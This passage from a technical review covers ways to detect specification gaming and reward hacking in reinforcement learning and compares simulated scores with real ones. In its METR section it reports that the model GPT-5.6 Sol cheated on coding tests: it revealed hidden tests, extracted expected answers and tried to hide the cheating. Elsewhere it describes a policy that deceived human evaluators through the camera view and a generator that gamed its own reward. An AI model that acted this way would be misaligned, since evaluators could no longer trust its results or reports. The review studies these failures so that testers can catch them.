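| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | up to 206% more | up to 152% more |
| Two-legged walking | 30% more | 56% more |
| Taxi in a grid of streets | up to 12% more | 23% fewer |

The results for diversity were more mixed. In two of the three tasks, neither method made a significant difference. In the moon landing, MAP-Elites found 189 percent more kinds of failing behaviour than random testing, and Novelty Search found 138 percent more, but the failures ended in less varied ways than under random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many places but then kept hitting the same edge of the terrain. Failures that look different at first may therefore have the same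 cause.

Later methods combine this idea with predictors trained on earlier records. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) searched for environments that were both likely to cause failure and different from those already chosen. They found up to 83 percent more distinct failures in a driving task, and 40 percent more in a parking task, than an earlier tool that considered only the likelihood of failure.

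Xu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail predictor with a learned simulator that predicts the whole episode. With the same number of runs in the ordinary simulator, their best combinations found on average 22 to 79 percent more new failures than the best earlier combinations. The tester uses the learned simulator only to choose environments, then runs the policy in the ordinary simulator. A learned simulator can be badly wrong, as the fireball case showed, but here its errors can only waste tests or hide a failure, not create a false one.

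### Regret

Designers can't always guarantee that every environment is solvable. Regret offers a way to avoid impossible environments during the search. It is the difference between the best score any policy could expect in an environment and the score of the policy under test. In the notation used earlier for a policy θ in an environment ξ,

regret(θ, ξ) = max J(θ′, ξ) − J(θ, ξ)

where the maximum is over all possible policies θ′. In this invented example, a policy has to reach a goal in a maze:

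| Maze | Policy's score | Best achievable score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very long route | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Goal moved from its usual corner | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A search for low scores would return the first maze, where every policy fails, while a search for high regret would return the third, which shows a flaw in this particular policy.

The best achievable score is usually unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates it by training a second policy for comparison. The paper's method, PAIRED, also trains a generator that designs the environments. The generator's reward is the comparison policy's score minus the main policy's score, so it is zero for a maze that neither can solve. If faster solutions score higher, the reward is greatest for the easiest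 mazes that the main policy fails, and these are also likely to be the easiest for a tester to interpret.

Dennis and colleagues used PAIRED to train policies, then measured how well those policies handled new mazes. In the two hardest mazes, which a person had designed, the PAIRED policies succeeded in 40 and 18 percent of trials. Policies trained against a generator built only to lower their scores succeeded in 10 and 0 percent, and policies trained on random mazes never succeeded.

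Comparing policies can also help sort environments after a search. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes running several policies on each test case to find cases that are hard for policies in general. Someone looking for one policy's exploit would instead want environments where that policy fails and most others succeed.

### Using regret against the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used regret to train policies that pursue the intended goal. In one of their tasks, a simulated mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, so a policy that always heads for that corner does well. Only a maze with the cheese somewhere else distinguishes this policy from one that seeks the cheese.

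Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and one training maze in 1,000 has the cheese outside its usual place. Ignoring the cheese then lowers a policy's average score by at most 0.001, and training may stop before correcting such a small loss. But the policy's regret in those rare mazes may be close to 1, so a generator that selects mazes for high regret will choose them repeatedly.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let ε be the amount by which training falls short of its objective. If revealing environments make up a share no larger than ε, training for the highest average score can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Minimax regret training instead tries to make the policy's largest regret in any environment as small as possible. If policies can observe which environment they are in, some policy has zero regret in all of them, so a policy trained to within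 ε of the minimax objective has a regret of at most ε in every environment. The same bound therefore holds for any mixture of environments, including the mixture the policy meets in deployment.

The experiments compared ordinary domain randomization with two methods that estimate regret, PLR and ACCEL. PLR stores the environments with the highest estimated regret and reuses them for training. ACCEL also makes edited copies of stored environments. With domain randomization, the mouse learned to head for the corner unless about 10 percent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Both regret methods prevented this when the share was only 1 percent.

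The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret values, which the researchers calculated by solving every environment with a separate program. It did well in all three of their tasks even when only one training environment in 100,000 was revealing. When no training environments were revealing, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create some that were. This limit applies to any search, since testers can't find an environment that their generator can't produce.

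A more realistic version of the method estimates the best achievable score in an environment from the highest score reached there so far. In a harder task with keys and treasure chests, policies rarely got a high score in the revealing environments by chance, so the estimated regret there was too low, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary domain randomization.

Some regret may also be unavoidable, for example when a policy can't see which of two corridors leads to the goal. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that a generator can get stuck on environments where the policy can't reduce its regret. Learning then stalls, even though the policy could still improve in other environments. A search during testing could get stuck in the same way.

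Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the score correctly rewards the intended goal in the revealing environments. If the score is flawed, an exploit can have lower regret than honest behaviour. In the invented example from earlier sections, an exploiting policy scores 0.95 wherever its exploit works, while the honest policy scores 0.70. If 0.95 is the best achievable score there, the exploiter has no regret and the honest policy has a regret of 0.25. Training on such environments would push the honest policy towards the exploit. The exploiter has high regret only where its exploit fails. If 0.70 is the best achievable score there, its score of 0.30 gives it a regret of 0.40.

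### When the generator games its own score

The generator in PAIRED is also a learned policy, and it can game its own score. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which Dennis and colleagues tried PAIRED on a simulated robot. The generator changed the resistance of the robot's joints while the robot was moving, instead of designing a maze in advance. It was supposed to make the task equally hard for both policies.

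The generator applied stronger forces to the main policy and made the task easier for the comparison policy. This widened the gap between their scores, which the generator's reward measured. The gap was no longer a good indicator of the main policy's weaknesses, and training failed.

The researchers didn't fully establish how the generator distinguished the two policies. The policies may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position showed which one was in control. The comparison policy might even have learned to return to positions that the generator could recognize, since its reward also grew with the gap.

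The published paper reports a better result for a similar experiment, in which the generator applied forces to the joints of a one-legged hopping robot. The policy trained with PAIRED coped well with changes in mass and friction. Dharna and colleagues don't explain how the two experiments are related, so the anecdote shows only that this kind of collusion can happen.

In the maze version, the generator has much less opportunity to favour one policy, because it finishes building the maze before either policy moves and both policies face the same maze. Testers can do the same in other searches by fixing all the conditions before an episode starts. If the conditions have to change during the episode, testers can record the changes and replay them identically for both policies.

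### Environments where scoring rules disagree

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) look for environments where several plausible scoring rules would lead to different behaviour, and ask the designer which behaviour is right. They aim to expose flaws in the scoring rule that random variation often leaves hidden.

Suppose a designer working on CoastRunners hasn't decided whether to reward hitting targets or progress along the course. On a course where all the targets lie along the route and never reappear, both rules may lead to the same race. If they do, testing on a hundred such courses won't help the designer choose. On a course with a lagoon full of reappearing targets, an agent rewarded for hitting targets will circle the lagoon, while one rewarded for progress will race. Comparing the two will show the designer that rewarding targets is the wrong rule.

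He and Dragan's method works in rounds:

1. The designer writes a scoring rule that produces good behaviour in the environments seen so far.
2. A program treats this rule as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a final answer. It gives a candidate rule more weight if the designer's rule produces behaviour that scores well under the candidate.
3. For each of many possible environments, the program estimates how much the designer's next answer would reduce its uncertainty about the right rule.
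4. It proposes the most informative environment, and the designer revises the rule.

When two candidate rules are equally likely, the designer's answer in an environment provides no information if both rules lead to the same behaviour there. It provides one bit, the maximum possible, if the rules lead to different behaviour and the answer eliminates one of them.

The researchers tested the method on a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The scoring rule was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. In experiments with simulated designers, whose true preferences the researchers knew, the method found better rules than choosing environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. One revealing environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current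 rule led to a crash.

They then asked 14 robotics experts to design rules over four rounds. In the final test, the rules from the new method led to the fewest violations on average, such as collisions and driving off the road. Some of the environments that the experts rated as most revealing involved no violation. In several, the car narrowly avoided a collision. Passengers would probably object to such driving, but a search that counted violations would have missed it.

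The method can find the right rule only if the candidates include something close to it. A designer can add features, but the program can't generate new ones. He and Dragan also assume that the model of the world is accurate, so the method isn't designed to find simulator quirks. The method has to compute the best behaviour for each plausible rule in each possible environment, which is fast for a simplified car but could be very slow if every case required separate reinforcement learning.

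### Exploits that never lower the score

An exploit that works everywhere, like the one in the invented example that never fails, gives a search for low scores nothing to follow.

With a second measure of the intended outcome, the search can target environments where the score is high but the second measure is low. The invented exploit would produce this gap in the first environment tested. The search is useful when the gap is large in only a few environments.

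Most of the methods above can use a second measure with little change. Uesato and colleagues' predictor, for instance, needs only a record of which episodes failed, and the tester can decide what counts as a failure. Novelty Search doesn't use the score, so it can find a strange behaviour that scores well. If it classifies episodes by the angle of the robot's body, it will separate a robot that slides on its back from one that walks. Someone still has to look at the episodes and notice that sliding wasn't the aim.

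A search for the largest gap between the policy's score and a second measure will also favour environments where the second measure is wrong. For example, if a camera checks whether a robot is holding a cup, the search may keep returning scenes in which something hides the cup from the camera. The tester should therefore watch the episodes with the largest gaps before concluding that the policy has gamed its score.

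## Telling specification gaming from ordinary failure

A lower score in a new environment may mean that an exploit stopped working, that a skill didn't carry over or that the task became impossible. A score that stays the same may come from real skill or from an exploit that works in both environments. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to measure the intended outcome in both environments, using a method that doesn't share the score's flaws.

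### Comparing the score with the outcome

In the table below, the score holds if it stays near its original level. The outcome holds if the policy actually does about as well in the new environment as its original score implied.

| | Outcome holds | Outcome falls |
|---|---|---|
| Score holds | Likely reading: a real skill that carries over. Next check: look for a flaw that both measures share. | Likely reading: an exploit that also works in the new environment. Next check: watch the episodes with the widest gap, then remove the suspected flaw. |
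| Score falls | Likely reading: the scoring rule rejects valid work. Next check: review the episodes it counted as failures. | Likely reading: a broken exploit, a skill that didn't carry over, or an impossible task. Next check: measure the outcome in the original environment and run other policies in the new one. |

When both measures fall, the results in the new environment can't identify the cause. These invented figures, for a walking policy moved to a new floor, show what the two extra checks add:

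| Cause | Original score | Original outcome | New score | New outcome | Best other policy, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit broke | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The skill didn't carry over | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The task became too hard | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The exploiting policy already walked badly on the old floor, but nobody had measured its walking there. The last column is weaker evidence. If any policy succeeds, that proves the task is possible, but ten policies may all fail at a possible task because they lack the same skill.

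Real cases often involve both gaming and ordinary failure. The score is the sum of real achievement and gaming gain (S = V + E), so a change in the score is the sum of the changes in both. If a score falls from 0.95 to 0.40 while the measured outcome (V) falls from 0.60 to 0.35, then 0.25 of the 0.55 drop comes from lost skill and 0.30 from lost gaming.

A split like this needs a fairly precise outcome measure. Suppose reviewers grade 25 episodes in each of two environments, and the grades have a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error is then 0.08 for each average and about 0.11 for the difference between them. The reviewers could detect that a policy which scored 0.95 had only ever achieved 0.30 by their grades, but they couldn't reliably detect a 0.1 loss of skill.

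### Finding an independent measure

One option is to score policies with a second rule that the team doesn't use for training or for choosing between candidates. If a walking robot is scored on the distance it covers, the second rule could be the share of time steps in which only its feet touch the ground. A robot that slides along on its back scores well on the first rule and very badly on the second.

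The two rules should also use different sources of information. If each wrongly accepts 10 percent of failed episodes and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only 1 percent. If they read the same faulty simulated positions, both may accept the same 10 percent. Even two rules that read correct positions can leave out the same condition. In the robot benchmark where a checker accepted a mouse that the gripper was still holding above its stand, a more accurate test of horizontal position would have made the same mistake, but a test for contact between the mouse and the stand would have rejected the episode.

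Physical plausibility checks look for events that couldn't happen outside the simulator. The PhysX engine ejected the can from a basket at 22 metres per second, about the speed an object reaches after falling 25 metres. Nothing had thrown or dropped the can, so a simple speed limit for released objects would have flagged the episode.

Checks for violations of physics can flag normal behavior and miss some gaming. In hide-and-seek, a natural test is whether a player and the box it is holding speed up without an outside push. That would catch the seekers who surfed on boxes, but it would also flag every player who ran across the floor, because the simulator moved all players by applying a force directly to their bodies. A more useful check would flag only players who accelerate while they are off the ground. No check of this kind would have caught the CoastRunners boat, which obeyed its simulated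 physics while it circled for points.

Once testers suspect a particular quirk, they can remove it and run the same policy again from the same starting states. For box surfing, this would mean cancelling a player's pushing force whenever the player isn't touching the floor. A large drop in performance is strong evidence that the policy relied on the quirk, because nothing else has changed.

However, the repair may also make the task harder for honest policies, so testers should run one of those as well. If the suspect policy's score falls from 0.95 to 0.35 and the honest policy's falls from 0.70 to 0.65, the suspect has lost 0.55 more than the added difficulty alone would explain. This difference can still overstate how much the suspect gained from gaming. When the exploit stops working, a policy that has always relied on it may reach situations it never trained in and do the intended task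 worse than it did before the repair.

### The claw in front of the camera

A person judging a policy sees only what the recording shows, which limits human judgement as an independent measure even though people know what they wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies from human judgements alone. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked better. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the score for reinforcement learning.

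In one experiment with this method, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI reported that the policy instead learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved clips of this behaviour, so the training algorithm reinforced it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

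The human evaluators' judgments served as the scoring rule here, and they were flawed because the evaluators saw the scene from only one viewpoint. A camera can't show a gap that lies along its line of sight. If a distant camera moves round the object by an angle α from that line, a gap of length d appears d × sin α wide. A 10-centimetre gap therefore appears less than 2 centimetres wide after the camera moves 10 degrees, and reaches its full width at 90 degrees.

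A second camera is most useful if training never uses it. If evaluators see both views during training, the policy may find a position that looks right from both. Raising the hand by 20 centimetres to see whether the object rises with it would be a harder test to fool, because it doesn't depend on appearance.

Policies can also tamper less physically with what an observer sees. Dharna and colleagues describe a game-playing system that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to appear successful. A reviewer relying on the same distorted view would also have been fooled, but the distortion would not have affected a record of the game's underlying state.

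Reviewers should therefore watch whole episodes, from several angles, without knowing the scores. A random sample lets them estimate how common gaming is. They can add the highest-scoring episodes to find exploits faster, as long as they keep those out of the estimate.

### Moving the coin

Sometimes the tester can keep the original score as the measure and only needs to change the environment in the right way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with the CoinRun policy that learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. When they moved the coin from the end to random places, the policy still handled the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin.

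During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so scores couldn't show whether a policy had learned to get the coin or to reach the end. Moving the coin separated the two goals. The score still rewarded only getting the coin, so a policy that ran to the end scored lower.

In S = V + E, the gaming gain E was zero before and after the change, so any fall in the score S was a fall in real achievement V. This does not hold for specification gaming. If a checker accepts a mouse that is still in the gripper, moving the stand will not lower the score, because the checker applies the same flawed rule at the new position.

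Even in CoinRun, testers can't fully explain a failure from the score alone. Suppose the coin lies on the direct route to the end in 40 percent of levels. A policy that ignores the coin will collect it by accident in those levels and score 0.40, but a clumsy policy that is looking for the coin could also score 0.40. In the levels they fail, the first policy reaches the end without the coin, while the second falls into a pit on the way to it. Testers need to record both how often a policy fails and what it achieves when it does.

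Langosco and colleagues found a similar problem in a maze with keys and treasure chests. The score rewarded opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training, keys were scarcer than chests, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the policy kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Both experiments depended on knowing which two things to separate, and one change may leave other explanations open. For example, moving the coin doesn't distinguish a policy that heads for the end of the level from one that keeps going right. To tell those apart, the tester would need a level that ends on the left.

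Making the same change during training can also reduce the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the policy ran past it less often.

### When a better policy makes a score worse

A scoring rule can track the intended outcome well for weak policies and stop doing so for stronger ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training policies of different abilities on flawed scores in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control, and an Atari game. They varied the size of the neural network, the length of training, and how precisely the policy could observe and act. In each setting they also recorded a "true" reward that the policy didn't train on.

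More capable policies often earned a higher score but a lower true reward than weaker ones. In some cases the true reward fell abruptly once capability passed a threshold. In one traffic task, the policy controlled a few of the cars, and the score was the average speed of all the cars. Larger networks learned to keep their own cars still so that the other traffic could go faster, which greatly increased the average journey time.

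A policy scored on average speed can score higher by making one car wait. In a hypothetical case where 21 cars merge and all drive at 18 metres per second, their average speed is 18. If one car waits and the other 20 drive at 25, the average is 23.8, although the waiting car never arrives. The scoring rule can look sound when it is tested with a small network that hasn't discovered this strategy.

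These policies were small by current standards, so the results are better evidence that such thresholds exist than of where they lie today. They also imply that an audit of a scoring rule can become outdated. A team that enlarges its network or trains it for longer should measure the outcome again, even if the environments and the rule haven't changed.

Changing the learning algorithm can have a similar effect. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how experts write scoring rules. The true aim is often an event too rare to learn from, so experts use a rule that gives reward more often and adjust it until their algorithm does well on the task. The experiments confirmed that this can overfit the rule to one algorithm and its settings, so it works less well with others.

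In one of their tasks, a simulated animal has to avoid hunger but can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different places. The researchers watched experts write reward functions for this task and found signs of the same overfitting. The experts also tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, while a learning algorithm adds up rewards over the whole episode.

That mistake can turn a sensible ranking into a bad rule. Suppose a rule gives 1 point per step when the animal is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.9 when it is only hungry, and nothing when it is thirsty. An animal that stays beside the water and never eats, always hungry but never thirsty, earns 90 points in 100 steps. One that travels back and forth between food and water might spend 50 steps neither hungry nor thirsty, 20 only hungry and 30 thirsty, and earn 68.

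A second algorithm is a useful test of the rule. If it earns a higher score than the first but produces a worse outcome, the rule was probably already flawed and the first algorithm hadn't found the flaw. If both the score and the outcome are worse, the second algorithm may just be unable to learn from a rule tuned for the first.

### Automatic detectors

Nobody can watch every episode, so researchers have tried to detect gaming automatically. Pan and colleagues proposed comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one. Their detectors measured how much the two differed in their choice of actions and flagged large differences. Different detectors did best on different tasks. The approach can also flag a policy that differs from the trusted one because it is better. For example, a detector that had learned ordinary Go would have flagged AlphaGo's Move 37.

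In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and tested them on 15 environments, including three they built to provoke gaming. One detects changes in the ratio of score to true performance. Others detect unusual sequences of actions, extreme scores, or interference with the scoring program. The paper reports that 78.4 percent of flagged episodes involved gaming (precision) and that the detectors flagged 81.7 percent of gamed episodes (recall).

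Those figures rest on 2,156 episodes labelled by hand by three experts, who agreed closely. The other 13,091 episodes had no human labels, so the researchers counted an episode as gamed if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and exclude those episodes from the precision and recall calculations. Readers who take the headline figure of more than 15,000 analysed episodes as the size of the validation would therefore overestimate it about sevenfold.

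The labels also depend on what the researchers took the true objective to be. They had a panel of five experts define it for each environment, and they give energy efficiency as an example for simulated robots that run and hop. A designer who only wanted speed might not say that a fast, wasteful runner was gaming the specification. Some of the detectors also need the true performance as an input, so they can't replace an independent measure of it.

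In January 2026 Shihab and colleagues revised the paper and renamed it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. An evaluator stress test changes something that shouldn't affect the score, such as the formatting of a written answer, and checks whether the score changes. This is the reverse of moving the coin, since it keeps the real achievement fixed and varies what an exploit might depend on. The revision reports 78.4 and 81.7 percent for the stress test, but the 2025 version reported the same figures for the six detectors and described no stress test. Unless a new experiment happened to produce identical results, these figures are evidence only about the detectors.

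Precision also depends on how common gaming is. The experts found it in 21.3 percent of the labelled episodes, or about 459. At the reported rates, the detectors would catch 375 of those and wrongly flag about 103 of the 1,697 episodes without gaming, a false alarm rate of 6 percent. If a team ran the same detectors on 10,000 episodes of which only 1 percent involved gaming, the detectors would catch 82 gamed episodes and raise about 600 false alarms, so only 12 percent of the flagged episodes would involve gaming. The detectors could still save work by choosing which episodes people watch, but the number they flag would greatly overstate how often the policy games its score.

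### Counting gamed episodes

After finding gamed episodes, the tester has to decide how to score them. If the task has a graded score, it is best to replace that score with the outcome the policy really achieved. For example, a robot that covered half the distance properly and slid the rest would get credit for the half it covered properly. If the task is pass-or-fail, the simple options are to count a gamed episode as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it.

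The choice matters most when gaming is concentrated in the hardest tasks. In a hypothetical test, a policy attempts 50 short tasks and 50 long ones. It completes 45 of the short tasks as intended and fails 5. It completes 5 of the long tasks as intended, fails 15 and games 30.

| Gamed episodes count as | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Nothing (discarded) | 90% | 25% | 71% |
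| Successes | 90% | 70% | 80% |

Discarding tasks assumes that the policy would have done as well on them as on the others. That assumption is too generous if the policy games the tasks it can't solve. Discarding also leaves only 20 long episodes here, so the overall figure mostly describes short tasks.

In June 2026, METR (2026), which tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

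METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

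Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the results under each treatment:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Successes | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. As in the invented example, discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which helps to explain the very wide confidence interval. Both higher estimates far exceed the length of the longest tasks in the test, so they depend on extending a fitted curve to lengths where METR had no results. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

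The estimates still measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how much the model accomplished within the rules. This probably underestimates what it could have done, since a model may cheat on a task it is able to solve. The lower estimate is sensible for planning what work to delegate. It is less cautious for judging whether a model has become dangerously capable, and it gives the model no credit for the skill of getting into hidden tests.

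All three estimates depend on detecting the cheating. Under METR's usual rule, an undetected attempt counts as an honest success, and an honest solution wrongly flagged as cheating counts as a failure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model also tried to hide its cheating. METR adds that its test prompts can influence how often models cheat, so the rate depends partly on the test.

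The best remedy is to repair the affected tasks and run them again. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that being able to run code gives an agent many new ways to find unintended solutions. Testers can move the hidden tests and expected answers to a computer that the model can't reach, then repeat the episodes in which it cheated. Each new result will be an honest success, a failure or a new exploit, and only a new exploit still requires a decision about how to count it. Until then, a report should give the number of gamed episodes and the result under each way of counting them, because a reader who sees only "11.3 hours" can't tell how much that figure depends on the way they were counted.

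## Checking simulated scores against other simulators and real systems

Varying the environments within one simulator doesn't remove the quirks they all share. Testers can expose these quirks by running the policy in a different simulator or on the real system and comparing the results. Real trials give better evidence but are slow, so testers also need to know what they can infer about thousands of simulated episodes from a few real trials.

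### A robot that walked better in simulation

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured the reality gap on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers determined each gait, and the score was the distance the robot covered in 10 seconds. The researchers evolved gaits in a simulator, then tried the best gait from each of ten runs on the robot. These gaits averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm in reality.

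The standard deviation was 55 mm in simulation and 425 mm in reality. Gaits with nearly the same simulated score therefore performed very differently on the robot, where some must have barely moved it while others made it walk reasonably well.

Because each gait depended on only two numbers, the researchers could map all the possibilities by testing 5,500 gaits on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one had only one. Some of the gaits with the highest simulated scores did very badly on the robot. Many others covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits, but evolution did not favor them over gaits that benefited from the simulator's errors.

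Mouret and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how the simulator handled slipping feet and to unstable gaits, in which small errors grow quickly.

### Learning where to trust the simulator

Their remedy, the transferability approach, uses a few real tests to predict which simulated gaits will behave the same way on the robot. It works as follows:

1. Run a few gaits both in the simulator and on the robot, and measure how far apart the robot's two paths are.
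2. Describe every gait by its simulated distance, the average height of the robot's body and the direction it faces at the end.
3. Predict how well an untested gait will transfer from the results for tested gaits with similar descriptions.
4. Breed from gaits that combine a long simulated distance with a good predicted match.
5. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the rest of the population on the robot, and update the predictions.
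6. After 200 generations, choose the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted match is good enough.

Step 3 uses a weighted average that gives more similar gaits more weight. Suppose the weight is one divided by the square of the difference between the two gaits' descriptions. If a new gait differs by 1 unit from a tested gait whose paths were 100 mm apart, and by 2 units from one whose paths were 600 mm apart, the weights are 1 and 0.25. The predicted mismatch is (100 + 150)/1.25, or 200 mm.

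Predicting how far the real robot will travel would require a model of how the whole robot moves, whereas a simple sign may be enough to show that a gait won't transfer. For example, simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so body height alone can identify those gaits.

With a population of 40 and about ten tests on the robot, the method found gaits that covered nearly the same distance in simulation and on the robot. These gaits went significantly further on the robot than those from any of the alternatives, which included evolving directly on the robot with 20 tests and adjusting a simulated gait after transfer. The method gives up some performance by keeping to gaits that the simulator models accurately, and its gaits fell short of the best possible ones, which covered about 1,500 mm both in simulation and in reality.

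This was an easy problem, with two numbers to choose and many good solutions. The method also doesn't correct a flawed score, because a robot that lurches along on its knees may move exactly the same way in both worlds and get an excellent predicted match.

### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues asked whether simulated scores could predict which of several navigation policies would work best on a real robot. The robot had to use a camera and an accurate position sensor to reach a point specified by its distance and direction. An episode succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the point.

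The researchers trained nine policies in Habitat, a simulator that uses 3D scans of real buildings. The policies differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used for training. To compare simulation with reality, they placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory and scanned the room in three arrangements. Each policy attempted the same five routes three times in each arrangement, both in the scan and in the room. The 405 real episodes took 40.5 hours, and the 405 simulated ones took less than a minute.

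With the settings of a 2019 public competition, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated episode, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, where 1 means the two rise together in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

One cause was the way the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, while the real robot has bumpers that stop it on contact. Policies learned to use this sliding to get around obstacles. The scoring program also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through a wall, so sliding could make a route look shorter than any route the robot could take.

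Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of motor noise, without retraining the policies. The correlation was highest with sliding off and no noise:

| Measure | Competition settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for route efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

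A failed episode gets a route efficiency of 0, and a successful one scores higher the closer its route is to the shortest one. The wrong pairs are those whose order by route efficiency differs between simulation and reality.

The improved correlations are probably a little too high. Kadian and colleagues chose the settings because they gave high correlations for these nine policies, then reported the correlations for the same policies. A fairer check would test the chosen settings on other policies.

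### Why unseen buildings didn't reveal it

The competition already tested policies in buildings they hadn't trained in, but every building had the same collision rule. Kadian and colleagues' results show how little such a test can reveal. They also scored the nine policies in other scanned buildings, which they had used to choose the final version of each policy but not to train it. Averaging their figures for route efficiency gives:

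| Policies | Other buildings, sliding on | Other buildings, sliding off | Real laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding on | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Six trained with sliding off | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

With sliding on, the three policies trained with sliding and the six trained without it score almost equally well in the other buildings. Turning sliding off lowers both groups' averages, because sliding helps any robot that brushes against a wall, but the policies trained with sliding lose more. Some of that difference may come from motor noise, which was absent when those three policies were trained but present for the other six.

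Kadian and colleagues say that policies relying on sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but in the laboratory the three policies trained with sliding did slightly better on average than the other six. The exploit made simulated scores a poor guide to real performance, but it didn't make the policies useless in a fairly open room.

### Testing in a second physics engine

Running a policy in another physics engine is much cheaper than testing it on hardware, and it can expose faults like the one that threw cans out of baskets in PhysX.

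But simulators often share faults. Kadian and colleagues note that sliding on collision was the default in two other simulators, MINOS and DeepMind Lab, and common in several more. Sliding makes movement smoother for a person playing a game. A team that checked its Habitat policies in one of those simulators might have seen them still score well and wrongly concluded that they were ready for a robot.

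Different engines may make similar approximations, such as treating bodies as perfectly rigid. Before treating agreement between two versions of a task as evidence, the team should list what the versions share, including anything it copied from the old one.

If a policy fails in a new physics engine, the new version of the task may be at fault. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, guarded against this with a policy already known to walk. He built a model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D in the MuJoCo engine and chose its friction and three other constants using only recorded data. Before testing any new policies, he required that the known policy, which other researchers had trained elsewhere and released, walk in his model. The policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes and followed speed commands about as accurately as in the recording.

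This shows that walking is possible in the new engine, so later falls are unlikely to mean that the task is impossible there. The engine may still differ from the real robot. When Singh replayed recorded motor commands in his model, its predictions were good for the first half second but had drifted badly after two seconds.

### When the simulator is a neural network

A learned simulator uses each prediction as part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up. Singh's audit examined one such published simulator, the Robotic World Model, which its developers trained on ANYmal D data.

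The policies described earlier, which almost never fell in simulation and then fell in all 80 physics episodes, did not come from the published simulator. Singh trained them in three versions that he had rebuilt from a small released recording. His training data amounted to only 0.13 percent of the 6 million steps that the original developers reported using. In the same pilot, he also trained a policy in the released simulator:

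| Simulator used for training | Score in that simulator | Episodes with a fall in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 2.07 | 10% |
| Rebuilt, version 1 | 5.13 | 100% |
| Rebuilt, version 2 | 3.95 | 100% |
| Rebuilt, version 3 | 3.79 | 100% |

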